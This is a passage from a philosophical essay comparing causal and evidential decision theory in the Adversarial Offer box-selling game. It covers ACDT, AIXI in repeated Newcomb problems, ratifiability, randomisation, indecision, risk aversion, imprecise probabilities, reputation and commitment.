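Several people who commented on Armstrong's post thought he had blamed the wrong thing. One argued that any agent could notice its results and use Bayes' theorem to work out its chance of tricking the predictor. This commenter considered an agent that can't learn this a straw man, and thought the example shows only that incorrect causal models produce bad predictions. Another held that a decision theory takes a model of the world as given and returns an act, so an agent with a bad model has made its mistake before it applies the decision theory.

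The reply was that the agent's model is accurate, and that CDT distorts it when the agent chooses. The agent would do better with an inaccurate model in which its answer caused the prediction.

The table supports this reply. After twenty losses, none of the causalist's beliefs are false, and he predicts his results as well as the evidentialist does. If a decision theory takes a model as given, then CDT has a good model here and still recommends playing. The second critic later granted that the example works against the conventional version of CDT, but not against versions that require a choice to be ratifiable.

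On a more charitable account from the same discussion, the causalist doesn't have to believe that his choices are uncaused and unpredictable. He only acts as if they were, because he thinks this is the rational way to choose when he can't control the prediction. The first critic thought this was worse than holding the false belief. A committed causalist would disagree, because causal decision theory is meant to ignore what an act merely indicates.

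### ACDT

Armstrong's remedy, in the follow-up post *ACDT*, is to let the agent learn a different causal model. Causal decision theorists often represent a decision as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, the agent removes every arrow that leads into it and asks what would follow if it set the act directly. Judea Pearl's "do" operator denotes this step. In Armstrong's game, the player's answer and the prediction are connected only through whatever made him predictable, and this step removes that connection.

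An agent that follows ACDT, short for "(a)causal decision theory", removes those arrows and then considers adding new ones from its decision to any other event in the graph. It compares the resulting graphs with its experience, keeps those that predict best, and chooses the act with the best effects according to them. Armstrong takes no position on what an added arrow stands for, which might be influence on the past or the presence of a predictor.

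The strength of the evidence is easy to calculate for a predictor who is 75% accurate. In the unlinked graph, the answer and the prediction are independent and match half the time. In the linked graph, they match 75% of the time. Each match therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the linked graph by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each miss multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A typical 36 rounds contain 27 matches and 9 misses, which gives

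1.5²⁷ × 0.5⁹ ≈ 111.

The evidence takes about 35 rounds, on average, to favour the linked graph by 100 to 1. Armstrong's game lasts four rounds on average at this accuracy, so that is about nine complete games. The average falls to 12 or 13 rounds at 90% accuracy and about seven at 99%.

The agent can change its behaviour long before the odds reach 100 to 1. A buyer who sees his results as he goes should stop buying boxes once the linked graph is twice as probable as the unlinked one, because a purchase is worth −$0.25 on the linked graph and +$0.50 on the unlinked one. If he thought the graphs equally probable at the start, two matches in a row would be enough.

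The player's starting beliefs matter a lot, though. Suppose he thinks it a thousand times more likely that his answers have no link to the predictions than that the predictor is 99% accurate. He will lose eleven rounds before he leaves Armstrong's game. Armstrong concedes that the method is slow and clunky, and suggests giving the agent better starting beliefs. For example, the designer could work out what evidence would convince a person that an accurate predictor exists, and build in a high probability for the linked graph given that evidence.

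ACDT isn't supposed to add every arrow that a correlation suggests. Armstrong illustrates this with XOR blackmail, in which a homeowner has heard a rumour that termites will cost her $1,000,000. An honest blackmailer who knows the truth sends her a letter only if she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or has termites and won't pay. An evidentialist who gets the letter pays, since paying is excellent evidence that she has no termites. According to Armstrong, an ACDT agent that faced enough such cases would learn that its decision is linked to the letter's arrival but not to the termites, and would refuse to pay.

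This works only if the record contains the right cases. Among homeowners who get a letter, everyone who pays has a sound house and everyone who refuses has termites. An agent that had seen only those cases could predict termites perfectly by assuming a causal arrow from payment to termites. To learn that the arrow is wrong, it would also need to know how often homeowners who got no letter have termites.

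### Causation or a common cause

The same difficulty arises in Armstrong's own game. We would expect a long run of matches if the player's answers caused the predictions, but also if his earlier disposition caused both. As long as he chooses in his usual way, each sequence of answers and predictions has the same probability under both explanations, so no amount of such data is evidence for one over the other.

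The player could tell the two explanations apart by letting a truly unpredictable coin choose his answers. If his answers cause her predictions, she will still match him 75% of the time. If his disposition causes both, the coin bypasses it and the match rate falls to 50%. About 32 such rounds would, on average, favour the right explanation by 100 to 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer exclude such a coin from the Adversarial Offer. A player who had one wouldn't need ACDT to protect him, because an even chance of $3 against $1 is a good bet by anyone's calculation.

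In Sjölander's notation, a record of the player's ordinary choices can be used to estimate E(U | A = a), the average result among those who chose a. Only the coin would let us estimate E(U(a)), the average result of making people choose a. ACDT represents the estimate from ordinary choices as an arrow and treats that arrow as a cause, so in this game its agent leaves based on the same numbers an evidentialist would use.

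One reader of *ACDT* raised a related doubt about whether causality is "this flexible and arbitrary". The reader argued that an agent that is unsure about the causal structure of the world could as easily be unsure about which decision theory is correct, and try several until one produced good results. The reader thought it would be easier to accept an acausal decision theory than a different causal structure.

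In his defence, Armstrong argues that our ideas about causation come from experience, so we would view causality differently if predictors like this one were common. He also argues that cutting every arrow into a decision was arbitrary, and that the extra arrows partly correct the problems this caused.

A result from Everitt and colleagues gives this defence some support. They can convert any model of the agent and its surroundings into a second model that gives every sequence of actions and observations the same probability but has only one possible hidden state, with all the uncertainty moved into chance. The change doesn't affect an agent that follows EDT and conditions on its next act. It can reverse CDT's recommendation, because CDT agrees with EDT whenever only one hidden state is possible, so a record of actions and observations doesn't settle what CDT recommends. They say that the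 modeller must decide where to put the uncertainty, and that a general principle for doing so is still an open question.

But a causalist can use more than the record. If he knows that the predictor wrote down her answer yesterday, he knows that today's choice didn't cause it, and he can reject the added arrow as false however well it predicts. ACDT saves the player's money by not using this causal knowledge to reject the arrow. Saving money may be a good reason to build an agent that way, but ACDT doesn't let a causalist leave Armstrong's game while keeping his theory.

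### AIXI in a repeated Newcomb problem

In a comment on *ACDT*, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy noted that the idea closely resembled an observation Kosoy had made earlier about AIXI. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, which no computer could run exactly. It considers every computable rule by which its observations and rewards might depend on its actions, gives simpler rules more weight, and drops the rules that its experience contradicts. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

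According to Kosoy, AIXI would learn to take one box if it faced Newcomb's problem repeatedly, because its model would come to predict that taking one box causes the money to appear. We could then regard AIXI as a causal decision theorist whose learned "causal" relationships differ from physical causality. Kosoy adds that philosophers usually take the model of the situation as given, while in this approach the agent learns it. By the same reasoning, AIXI would presumably soon learn in Armstrong's game that it loses 1 whatever it says, and leave.

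It is less clear what AIXI would do if it met Newcomb's problem only once, after long experience of ordinary physics. It might give most weight to rules under which the box is already full or empty, and so take both boxes. But a rule can also assign one reward to taking one box and another to taking both, without specifying what is in the box before AIXI acts. This question matters less when the problem is repeated, because AIXI can try each option and compare the rewards. Simpler algorithms that average their past rewards can do something similar.

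AIXI's framework also rules out one kind of predictor. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, imagines a predictor who reads the agent's probabilities for its choice. With ten boxes, she puts the prize in the first box that the agent thinks it has at most a 10% chance of choosing. The agent must then think it at least 90% likely that it will choose an empty box. AIXI avoids this result only because its framework assumes that the reward for an act doesn't depend on the probability AIXI gave that act. Hoang notes that critics have called this assumption unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world and open to study by others. Kosoy's comparison therefore doesn't extend to every predictor a causalist might meet.

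*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops the separation between agent and world. Its agents resemble AIXI but also predict their own actions and treat those actions as evidence about the rest of the world. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent cooperates because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this is evidential reasoning. Such an agent could leave Armstrong's game without pretending that its answer causes the prediction, but it would no longer be a causalist even in Kosoy's loose sense.

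Kosoy later developed the idea into infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent that can't assign a probability to every possibility judges its policies by their worst case. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working version and tested it on a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. The agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy with those prizes. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, so they showed that it can act well when it knows the predictor is accurate, but they didn't test whether it could learn this from its own losses.

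## Causal buyers who hesitate, randomise or doubt their own probabilities

An ACDT agent stops losing only once it treats its choice as a cause of the prediction. Other causalists want to avoid the buyer's loss of $0.25 a round without changing their beliefs about causation. They propose that the buyer toss a coin, remain undecided, or refuse to rely on a single set of probabilities.

### Tossing a coin

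Suppose the buyer chooses a box by flipping a coin that the seller can't predict. If exactly one box is full, he gains an average of $0.50 a round, as he did against a seller who guessed, and over a thousand rounds he is practically certain to finish ahead. If the seller predicted that he would decline, both boxes are full and he gains more.

An evidentialist would use this coin, because she values a toss at +$0.50, either box at −$0.25 and declining at $0. An orthodox causalist may not, because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, he never strictly prefers the coin. He values a toss at the average of what the two boxes are worth to him, which can't exceed the value of the better box. If he thinks there is a 60% chance that the seller predicted B1 and a 40% chance that the seller predicted B2, he values B1 at +$0.20, B2 at +$0.80 and a toss at +$0.50, so he buys B2. When the boxes look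 equally good, he doesn't mind tossing, but he may just as well choose alphabetically, in which case he would buy B1 every time and be easy to predict.

Even a tiny cost deters him from tossing the coin. If a toss costs one cent, it is worth +$0.49, while a causalist with even beliefs values either box at +$0.50. He therefore chooses a box without tossing, and his average falls from +$0.49 to −$0.25. Arif Ahmed's Dicing with Death uses the same effect in a version of Death in Damascus where the man can pay a small fee to let an unpredictable coin choose his city. Ahmed thinks he obviously should, but CDT doesn't recommend it.

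The seller can also make tossing a coin unprofitable. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that she empties both boxes if she sees the buyer take out a coin, or detects the brain activity of someone counting "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Tossing then causes the boxes to be empty, so the causalist has a causal reason to go back to picking a box, and he loses $0.25 a round. If he kept tossing and she always noticed, he would lose $1 a round. If she notices a fraction d of his tosses, he gains an average of 0.5 − 1.5d dollars per toss, so she makes money from him once she notices more than a third of them.

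A seller who can't watch the buyer might instead predict whether he will randomise, and leave both boxes empty if she thinks he will. This is less reliable, because a buyer who suspects it may decline. With a $3 prize, he declines if he thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that both boxes are empty and that B1 and B2 are otherwise equally likely to hold the prize. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that she can raise the prize to offset his suspicion. Suppose he thinks there is a 1/2 chance that both are empty, and half of such buyers do toss coins. He then gives each box a 1/4 chance of being full, so he buys if the prize is above $4. If she identifies every buyer who tosses a coin and predicts the others' choices with 75% accuracy, a purchased box is full only 1/8 of the time, so she profits from any prize below $8.

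Neal questions whether anyone can forbid randomising. In a related problem about insurance, he argues that a causalist in any realistic version would end up randomising in his head, even if he didn't want to. Prohibiting randomisation would then mean prohibiting him from using CDT. Neal leaves open whether this argument extends to the Adversarial Offer. If it does, no seller can predict a real causalist with 75% accuracy, and the causalist gains $0.50 on average.

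Oesterheld and Conitzer's computer program is a problem for this defence. The seller can predict a deterministic program whose code she knows, so Neal's argument would imply that such a program can't follow CDT at all, a conclusion Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory. Giving the program a source of random numbers may not help either. In a variant discussed in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), the predictor runs a simulation of the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation leaves. The best plan is to randomise between the boxes if the agent and its simulation can do so independently. Otherwise it is to take neither box, although a causalist will still find one that he thinks is at least 50% likely to be full. If the seller has an exact copy of the program's random-number generator, the program would lose $1 every round.

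### Requiring a choice to be ratifiable

Some causalists add the condition that a choice must be ratifiable. As the first section noted, none of the three options in the offer meets this condition. To calculate by how much each one fails, suppose that whenever the seller is wrong about a buyer who takes a box, she had predicted the other box. When she is wrong about a buyer who refuses, she is equally likely to have predicted either box.

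| What the buyer knows he will do | Value of B1 | Value of B2 | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.25 | +$1.25 | $0 |
| Buy B2 | +$1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Decline | +$1.63 | +$1.63 | $0 |

Declining would save his money, but it fails by the widest margin, because both boxes are then probably full.

A 50–50 toss of an unpredictable coin does pass the ratifiability test. If the causalist knows that he will toss, each box is worth +$0.50 and so is the toss, so he has nothing better to switch to. Ratifiability therefore gives him a reason to randomise that orthodox CDT lacks, and randomising earns him $0.50 on average.

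How far this protects him depends on what the seller can detect. Suppose she can learn the probabilities with which he will choose each option, but not his actual choice. Declining is always worth $0, so at a ratifiable mixture every option he might take has a causal expected value of at least $0. Because his actual choice is also independent of what is in the boxes, his long-run average matches that value and can't be a loss. To profit from him, the seller must either predict his actual choice or make sure that no mixture is ratifiable.

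In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the seller leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise. A causal buyer who knows that he will randomise therefore expects two empty boxes and would rather decline, but if he knows that he will decline, he expects two full boxes and would rather buy.

Arntzenius, in *No Regrets*, gives a reason to doubt that such a seller could exist: the seller would have to treat a buyer who is 100% inclined towards B1 completely differently from one who is 99.999% inclined. He thinks the laws of physics are probably continuous, and that no system governed by continuous laws could react this way. If the seller's reactions are continuous, a fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one stable set of probabilities. But a seller who watches for a coin toss doesn't need to measure inclinations so finely.

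Insisting on ratifiable choices can also lead to large losses when the agent can't avoid the decision without loss. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz describes a traveller who must choose between Aleppo, Damascus and Homs after a god has probably predicted where he will go. If he goes to Aleppo or Damascus, he loses 1 if the god expects him there and nothing if the god expects him in the other. If the god expects him in Homs, he loses 25 by going to either of those cities and 20 by going to Homs. Only Homs is ratifiable. If this happened every week and the god were nearly always right, a traveller who insisted on ratifiable choices would lose about 20 a week, while one who went to Aleppo would lose about 1. Schwarz is unsure about the case but is willing to consider that Homs might be the rational choice.

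### Deliberation that never settles

The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed a theory of how deliberation can change the beliefs it relies on. In Solomon's description, the agent works out the causal expected value of each option, becomes somewhat more confident that he will take the best one, revises his beliefs about the prediction to match, and starts again. He stops when another round would change nothing.

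Say the buyer begins by thinking that he is 60% likely to buy B1 and 40% likely to buy B2. The seller then predicted B1 with probability

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55,

which makes B1 worth +$0.35 and B2 worth +$0.65. He leans towards B2, which makes B1 look better, and he eventually comes to rest at 50–50, where both are worth +$0.50. Any inclination to decline fades away, because it makes both boxes look fuller.

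The theory's supporters disagree about what happens next:

- For Arntzenius, a rational person must have these balanced beliefs, and his "mixed decision" consists of nothing more than having them. He admits that this is odd, since his theory then evaluates beliefs about acts and not the acts themselves.
- Joyce, who doesn't count foreseeable regret against a choice, lets the agent pick either option once deliberation has nothing more to teach him.
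- Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, argues that CDT endorses whichever act is best by the agent's current beliefs, whether or not he has reached a balance. Deliberation costs time, and somebody who sees that it will end in a tie can "just pick".

None of these views stops the losses by itself. Reaching balanced beliefs doesn't make the buyer's eventual purchase any harder to predict. If the seller still predicts the chosen box 75% of the time, the buyer can deliberate impeccably before every round and lose $250 over a thousand rounds. Joyce and Armendt would say that each pick was rational. Armendt is also wary of letting the buyer flip a coin to avoid the losses, because adding an option changes the decision problem.

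Schwarz draws a stronger conclusion from the same instability. In his version of CDT, an act must have the highest expected value at the time of choice, so the buyer can't rationally decide to buy B1, to buy B2 or to decline. He should stay undecided, and something other than his reasons will then determine what he does. *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* describes this as a form of "reduced agency", in which the person controls his state of indecision but not how it ends. If the seller can't foresee how it ends, indecision works like a free coin toss. The buyer then gains an average of $0.50 a round, has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday to cancel the sale, and earns more than an evidentialist who declines.

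On this view, the causalist who loses his money was never following CDT properly. Schwarz suggests renaming the version that relies on beliefs from before deliberation "strawman CDT", and says he knows of nobody who has defended it. In a comment on the post, Dmitri Gallow replied that people had defended it to him in conversation. Gallow takes orthodox CDT to be the view that an act is permissible at a time if it maximises expected value at that time, and says Armendt has defended this view. A buyer whose deliberation is cut short can satisfy that condition by buying a box.

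### When the seller foresees how the indecision ends

Schwarz's post *Dicing with death* sorts cases by what the predictor can foresee. The table below shows the averages per round for the boxes when using a coin costs 10 cents. The right-hand column assumes that the evidentialist settles on an option herself and doesn't leave it to indecision.

| What the seller can foresee | Undecided causalist | Evidentialist |
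|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the end of his indecision | +$0.50 | +$0.40 (tosses) |
| The coin only | +$0.50 | $0 (declines) |
| The end of his indecision only | −$0.25 if he ends up buying | +$0.40 (tosses) |
| Both | −$0.25 if he ends up buying | $0 (declines) |

In the last two rows, even indecision isn't stable. A buyer who knows he is undecided expects to lose $0.25, but because he doesn't know which box he will end up with, taking either box looks worth +$0.50. If he moves towards one, the other looks better.

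Skyrms avoids this result by valuing indecision at the average of what the options are worth, here +$0.50. Schwarz objects that this ignores what an agent loses when their indecision is foreseen or punished. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) also argues that, in many such cases, mixed decisions rest on an incorrect calculation of expected utility. Gallow worries that if indecision counts as one more option, the theory will both require and forbid it. Schwarz replies that indecision isn't a further option but can still be the solution to a decision problem, in which case the losses specific to it must be counted.

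In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu doubts that the seller could foresee how the buyer's indecision will end. If Death, the predictor in Lu's example, simulates the man's deliberation, the simulation will reach the same tie that the man does. The man can't tell which way he will go, and Lu asks how Death could know better.

This argument's inference from what the agent can't know to what nobody can know is too quick. A simulation that includes whatever breaks the tie would reproduce the result, and a seller who has watched a few hundred rounds may have noticed a habit. A slight edge over chance is enough if she sets the prize to suit it. She could even exploit a buyer who follows the advice to stay undecided. If she were always right about people who dither and right 75% of the time about people who decide firmly, dithering would cost him $1 a round and a firm choice only $0.25.

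Schwarz doesn't claim to have a settled answer for this kind of seller. Perhaps every option is irrational, or perhaps decision theory offers no guidance here. Neither conclusion would help the buyer protect his money, since he will still do something in each round. A backup rule might help, and Schwarz mentions two possibilities.

One approach is to test groups of options for ratifiability. If the buyer knows only that he will buy one box or the other, buying either looks worth $0.50 and declining is worth $0, so the group "buy B1 or B2" passes the test. The rule then permits him to buy either box, and he loses $0.25 a round.

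The other is to rank the unstable states by what the agent can expect if he is in them. Buying B1, buying B2 and being undecided all score −$0.25, while declining scores $0. This supports Schwarz's intuition that declining is better than buying, and the buyer stops losing money. But these scores are the evidentialist's conditional expected values. A causalist who adopts this rule still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where a ratifiable choice exists, but he chooses as an evidentialist does whenever there is no ratifiable choice.

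### Disliking risk

Solomon's defence of risk-averse causalists concerns the Frustrater, in which an envelope holds a safe $40. He combines Skyrms's kind of deliberation with Buchak's theory, squaring the probabilities as in the earlier calculation. If the predictor is 90% accurate, the agent ends up about 85% confident that he will take the envelope, with about 7% for each box. A risk-neutral agent would end up certain that he won't take the envelope. Solomon leaves open whether these figures are only the agent's beliefs about what he will do or also his chances of doing it.

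This works much less well in the Adversarial Offer. Suppose the seller is 75% accurate and, as in Solomon's example, spreads her errors evenly over the other two predictions. The buyer is indifferent between a box and declining when

−$1 + (probability that the box is full)² × $3 = $0,

so each box must be full with probability 0.577. For that to be true he must be about 95% inclined to buy and only 5% inclined to decline. If he acts with those probabilities, he loses about $0.24 a round, almost as much as a buyer who doesn't mind risk.

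The two cases differ in what the agent gives up by taking the safe option. If the Frustrater predicts the envelope, each box holds $50, only $10 more than the envelope. If the seller of boxes predicts a refusal, the buyer can gain $2 from either box, so as he leans towards declining, buying soon becomes attractive again. To be content with declining, he would have to dislike risk so much that he would refuse a seven-in-eight chance of winning $2 against a one-in-eight chance of losing $1.

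A more accurate seller can also raise the prize enough to persuade this buyer to take the risk. If the prize is above $4, he prefers a box to declining, whatever he believes about her prediction. She can afford such a prize if she is more than 75% accurate. If she is 90% accurate and the prize is $5, he loses an average of $0.50 a round.

### Preparing for the worst case

Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss another repair, in which the buyer considers several probability distributions instead of settling on one. B1 is probably empty under one of them, and B2 is probably empty under another. He judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. If each box's probability of being full ranges from 25% to 75%, buying either box is worth −$0.25 in the worst case, which is the value the evidentialist assigns it. Declining is worth $0 under every distribution, so he declines.

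He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one on every probability distribution, including the worst. The rule therefore keeps the causalist's central principle, that one shouldn't choose an act if another would do better whatever the facts outside one's control.

It also gives him a reason, which an orthodox causalist lacks, to choose by tossing a coin. Whenever one box is less likely to be full, the other is more likely to be, so a toss is worth at least +$0.50 on every distribution. He would pay up to 50 cents for an unpredictable coin. If the seller starts emptying the boxes when she sees a coin, he goes back to declining and loses nothing.

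Whether the seller can exploit this buyer by changing the prize depends on how pessimistic he is. If his lowest probability that a box is full is 40%, he expects to gain at least $0.20 from buying a box with a $3 prize, so he buys and loses $0.25 a round, like the orthodox buyer. If his lowest probability is 25%, he buys only when the prize is above $4, and he makes a profit against a seller who is 75% accurate. He is safe as long as his lowest probability for a box is no higher than the chance that it is full when he buys it. An evidentialist values the box using that same chance, which this buyer uses only as a lower limit.

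To stay safe in this way, he also has to refuse some good offers. He passes up $500 over a thousand rounds if the seller is only guessing. His refusals also look strange taken together, because he knows at least one box is full but won't buy either. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent must accept one of two complementary bets, where one wins exactly when the other loses. Seamus Bradley, whose work Oesterheld and Conitzer cite, denies that this applies to people with imprecise probabilities.

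The rule is harder to follow over a long series of offers than for a single one if the buyer can see inside the boxes he leaves. After declining fifty times, he will have found both boxes full in about three quarters of the rounds. If he concludes that each box is at least 75% likely to be full next time, his expected gain from buying is at least $1.25, so he buys. To keep declining, he must still take seriously the possibility that the seller has predicted a purchase, however often she has predicted a refusal. An evidentialist can accept the same record without being tempted to buy, because for her it is evidence of what the boxes contain when she declines, not of what they would contain if she bought one.

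## Predictions made between rounds, and buyers who change their disposition

The buyer with a thousand locked pairs of boxes couldn't affect any prediction, because the seller had written them all down on Sunday. If she instead predicts each round only after the previous one has ended, what he does today may affect what she predicts tomorrow, and a causal decision theorist must count that effect like any other. Depending on how she makes her predictions, he may have a causal reason to pass up a box that looks worth buying today.

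### A seller who reads the record

The simplest seller expects the buyer to do whatever he did last time. If he bought B1 in the last round, she leaves B1 empty and puts $3 in B2. A buyer who alternates between the boxes finds the full one every time, and she loses $2 a round. She can also lose money if she expects him to take the box he has bought more often and tosses a coin when the counts are equal. If he always takes the box he has bought less often, he gains $2 in every second round and an average of $0.50 in the others, or $1.25 a round overall.

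No rule of this kind protects her from a buyer who knows it. Suppose she relies only on the record, perhaps with some coin tosses of her own, and he has seen the same record. By the argument that made the causalist buy in the single offer, at least one box is full with probability 1/2 or more. If he buys that box each time, he makes at least $0.50 a round on average. He learns nothing more about her prediction from his choice, because he already knows the rule and the record. An evidentialist in his place would therefore buy the same box. The two theories disagree only if the seller's predictions track something about the buyer's next choice that he can't see for himself.

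A buyer who usually declines causes the seller a different problem. Suppose he declines in three rounds out of four and she always expects him to decline. She is right 75% of the time, but both boxes are full whenever he buys, so he makes an average of $0.50 a round. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's calculation, 75% is the probability that a box is empty given that the buyer has bought it. Here that probability is zero, because she is right only in the rounds when he declines.

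Their evidence that a seller could do better comes from rock-paper-scissors, in which most people fall into patterns that an opponent can exploit. The online program they cite predicts a player's next move from the player's past moves and data from other players. It won 61% more often than it lost, which means it won about 62% of the rounds that didn't end in a tie. If a seller could predict which box a person will buy with the same accuracy, the buyer would still gain about $0.15 a round with a $3 prize. To make a profit, the seller would have to lower the prize to less than about $2.61. At $2.30, a causalist who thinks the boxes are equally likely to be full still values a purchase at +$0.15, but he loses about $0.12 on average. The comparison is loose, because people playing a game on a website may not try very hard to hide their habits, while a buyer who is losing money has more reason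 to.

### Reputation and the last round

A seller might be good at predicting which box the buyer will take and still be gullible about whether he will buy at all. Say she predicts his box correctly 75% of the time after a round in which he bought, but expects him to decline again after a round in which he declined. By declining today, he causes her to fill both boxes tomorrow. Let c be the chance that there will be another round. Looking one round ahead, the causalist values his options as follows:

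Decline today: $0 + c × $2

Buy today: $0.50 + c × $0.50

He declines if c is above 1/3. He can make $1,000 over a thousand rounds by alternately declining and buying, whereas buying every time would lose him about $250. He can profit from a reputation for declining only by buying, which ends the reputation.

A reputation for taking one box in Newcomb's problem is easier for a causal decision theorist to maintain. If the predictor expects her to repeat her last choice, giving up $1,000 in one round causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box in the next. She therefore takes one box in every round except the last, when her choice can't affect a later prediction.

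Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts a story from David Hume to show how cooperation can fail when people have no future dealings with each other. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. The neighbour will help first if she expects help in return. Normally the farmer would return it to protect his reputation, but he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. Once she has helped him, helping her would take effort and gain him nothing. She knows this, so she doesn't help him, and each of them harvests alone.

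The buyer's reputation can fail to protect him in the same way if the seller knows which round is last and how he reasons. She will expect him to buy in round 1,000 whatever he did in round 999. Declining in round 999 therefore gains him nothing, so he buys then too, and she foresees that as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so he buys a thousand boxes at an average loss of $0.25 each.

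This argument starts from the last round, so it can't be made if nobody knows when the series will end. Even then, a seller who notices that the buyer always buys in the round after he declines will stop filling both boxes. If her predictions of his purchases stay 75% accurate whatever his record, declining today can't make buying tomorrow profitable. He can improve his prospects only by changing what he will do tomorrow.

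### A seller who inspects the buyer between rounds

Suppose the seller ignores the record and examines the buyer himself before each round, by scanning his brain or reading his source code. She learns his disposition, the standing tendency that will produce his next choice. Before she looks, he can compare the dispositions she might find:

| Disposition she finds | Value to him per round |
|---|---|
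| Choose between the boxes by an unpredictable mix | +$0.50 |
| Decline | $0 |
| Stay as he is and buy predictably | −$0.25 |

He values keeping his disposition at −$0.25 because he views his next purchase as an outsider would, just as he did when he paid to cancel Tuesday's sale. His disposition affects what she will put in the boxes, so he has causal grounds for every line of the table. If changing his disposition were free, he would start randomising, or become a decliner if she punishes randomising. He would pay up to $0.75 a round for the first change and up to $0.25 for the second.

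Once the inspection is over, the buyer no longer has a reason to decline. If the seller identified him as a decliner, both boxes are probably full, and buying one is worth about $1.63 under the earlier assumptions about her errors. A buyer who could change back as freely would do so, and a seller who foresaw this wouldn't treat him as a decliner. So the change has to last until the round ends. A buyer who mixes isn't tempted in this way, because the mix is ratifiable.

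What he can save over a thousand rounds depends on when the seller inspects him. Assume that he can't change before the first inspection but can change freely afterwards:

| When she inspects him | When he changes | Total if he then mixes | Total if he then declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before round one | Never | −$250 | −$250 |
| Before round one and after round 500 | After round 500 | +$125 | −$125 |
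| Before every round | After round one | +$499.25 | −$0.25 |

With a single inspection, every prediction is made before round one, so no change the buyer makes later can affect what is in the boxes. He would turn down a free offer to become a decliner, because he thinks it would cost him at least $0.50 a round. He would still turn it down after 500 rounds, even if he knew he had lost about $125 and expected to lose as much again.

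In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the value of a commitment to a causalist depends on whether the prediction has been made. Before a Newcomb problem, an agent may pay $300,000 for a contract that obliges her to hand over $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Under the contract, taking the second box would gain her $1,000 but cost her $2,000, so she will take only one. If the predictor is nearly infallible and hasn't yet made the prediction, a causalist signs, because signing leaves her with about $700,000 instead of $1,000. If the predictor has already made the prediction, she refuses. An evidentialist refuses at either time, because she expects to take one box even without a contract.

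A causalist can defend this change of mind by pointing out that he loses his influence over the boxes at the inspection, so he has different things to consider before and after it. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this kind of defence for Newcomb's problem and note that evidentialists need it too. If both boxes are transparent, an evidentialist would pay beforehand to commit herself to taking one, but once she sees the contents she wants both. They think the defence fails for the buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid buying on Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction before Monday and he loses no influence between the two days. A buyer who changes his disposition just before an inspection can therefore justify his inconsistency better than one who pays to cancel a sale.

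### Blaming the lack of a commitment

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer can't bind himself to a course of action, which they consider realistic for human beings. A causalist might blame the buyer's losses on this inability. In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in this way against a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. Each piece is worth eating whatever she does about the others, but if she eats infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden. Causalists and evidentialists both eat every piece, so they gain 1 from the apple, lose 10 from the expulsion, and end with −9. If Eve could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number. The three philosophers concluded that agents do badly in such cases because they can't bind themselves, and that this doesn't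 reveal a defect in their decision theory.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence. Giving an agent the power to bind herself adds options, which creates a different decision problem. Good advice in the new problem doesn't excuse a theory's bad advice in the original one. Meacham accepts only a weaker principle, that we shouldn't blame a theory for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding. This principle doesn't help the buyer of boxes, because he can decline in every round, and an evidentialist does decline without binding herself.

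Some losses remain even if the causalist can commit himself to any future choice. Meacham imagines a predictor who fills the Newcomb boxes before the agent is born. No commitment the agent makes can influence the contents, so the causalist still takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Commitment also can't prevent the losses in a series of Adversarial Offers if every prediction precedes the buyer's first chance to change his disposition.

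Still, the power to bind himself would solve one problem for the causal decision theorist. Meacham borrows from Brian Skyrms the idea of a self-recommending decision rule, one that ranks the strategy its followers actually carry out among the best available. Just before an inspection, CDT is not self-recommending, because it ranks both mixing and declining above the buyer's habit of buying predictably. If the buyer can bind himself, he does, and he then carries out the strategy that CDT ranks highest.

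### Following the plan one would have made earlier

A buyer who can't bind himself might still act as if he had, an approach Oesterheld and Conitzer call policy-CDT. At each decision, he carries out the policy that CDT would have committed to at some earlier time. Planning ahead from the present isn't enough, since Everitt and colleagues prove that a causalist who evaluates his whole future policy makes the same prediction about what he will observe next as one who considers only his next act. Because he treats his later acts as interventions, they give him no new evidence.

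In the sale with a cancellation fee, policy-CDT has the buyer choose on Monday a policy for both days. Refusing both offers is better than paying $0.20 to cancel, so he doesn't pay, and the sure loss disappears. But the seller has already filled the boxes, so on Monday a policy of buying one of them still looks worth at least $0.50. He therefore buys a box on Tuesday, with an expected loss of $0.25 instead of a certain loss of $0.20. Policy-CDT makes no difference in the Adversarial Offer by itself, because the buyer makes only one decision.

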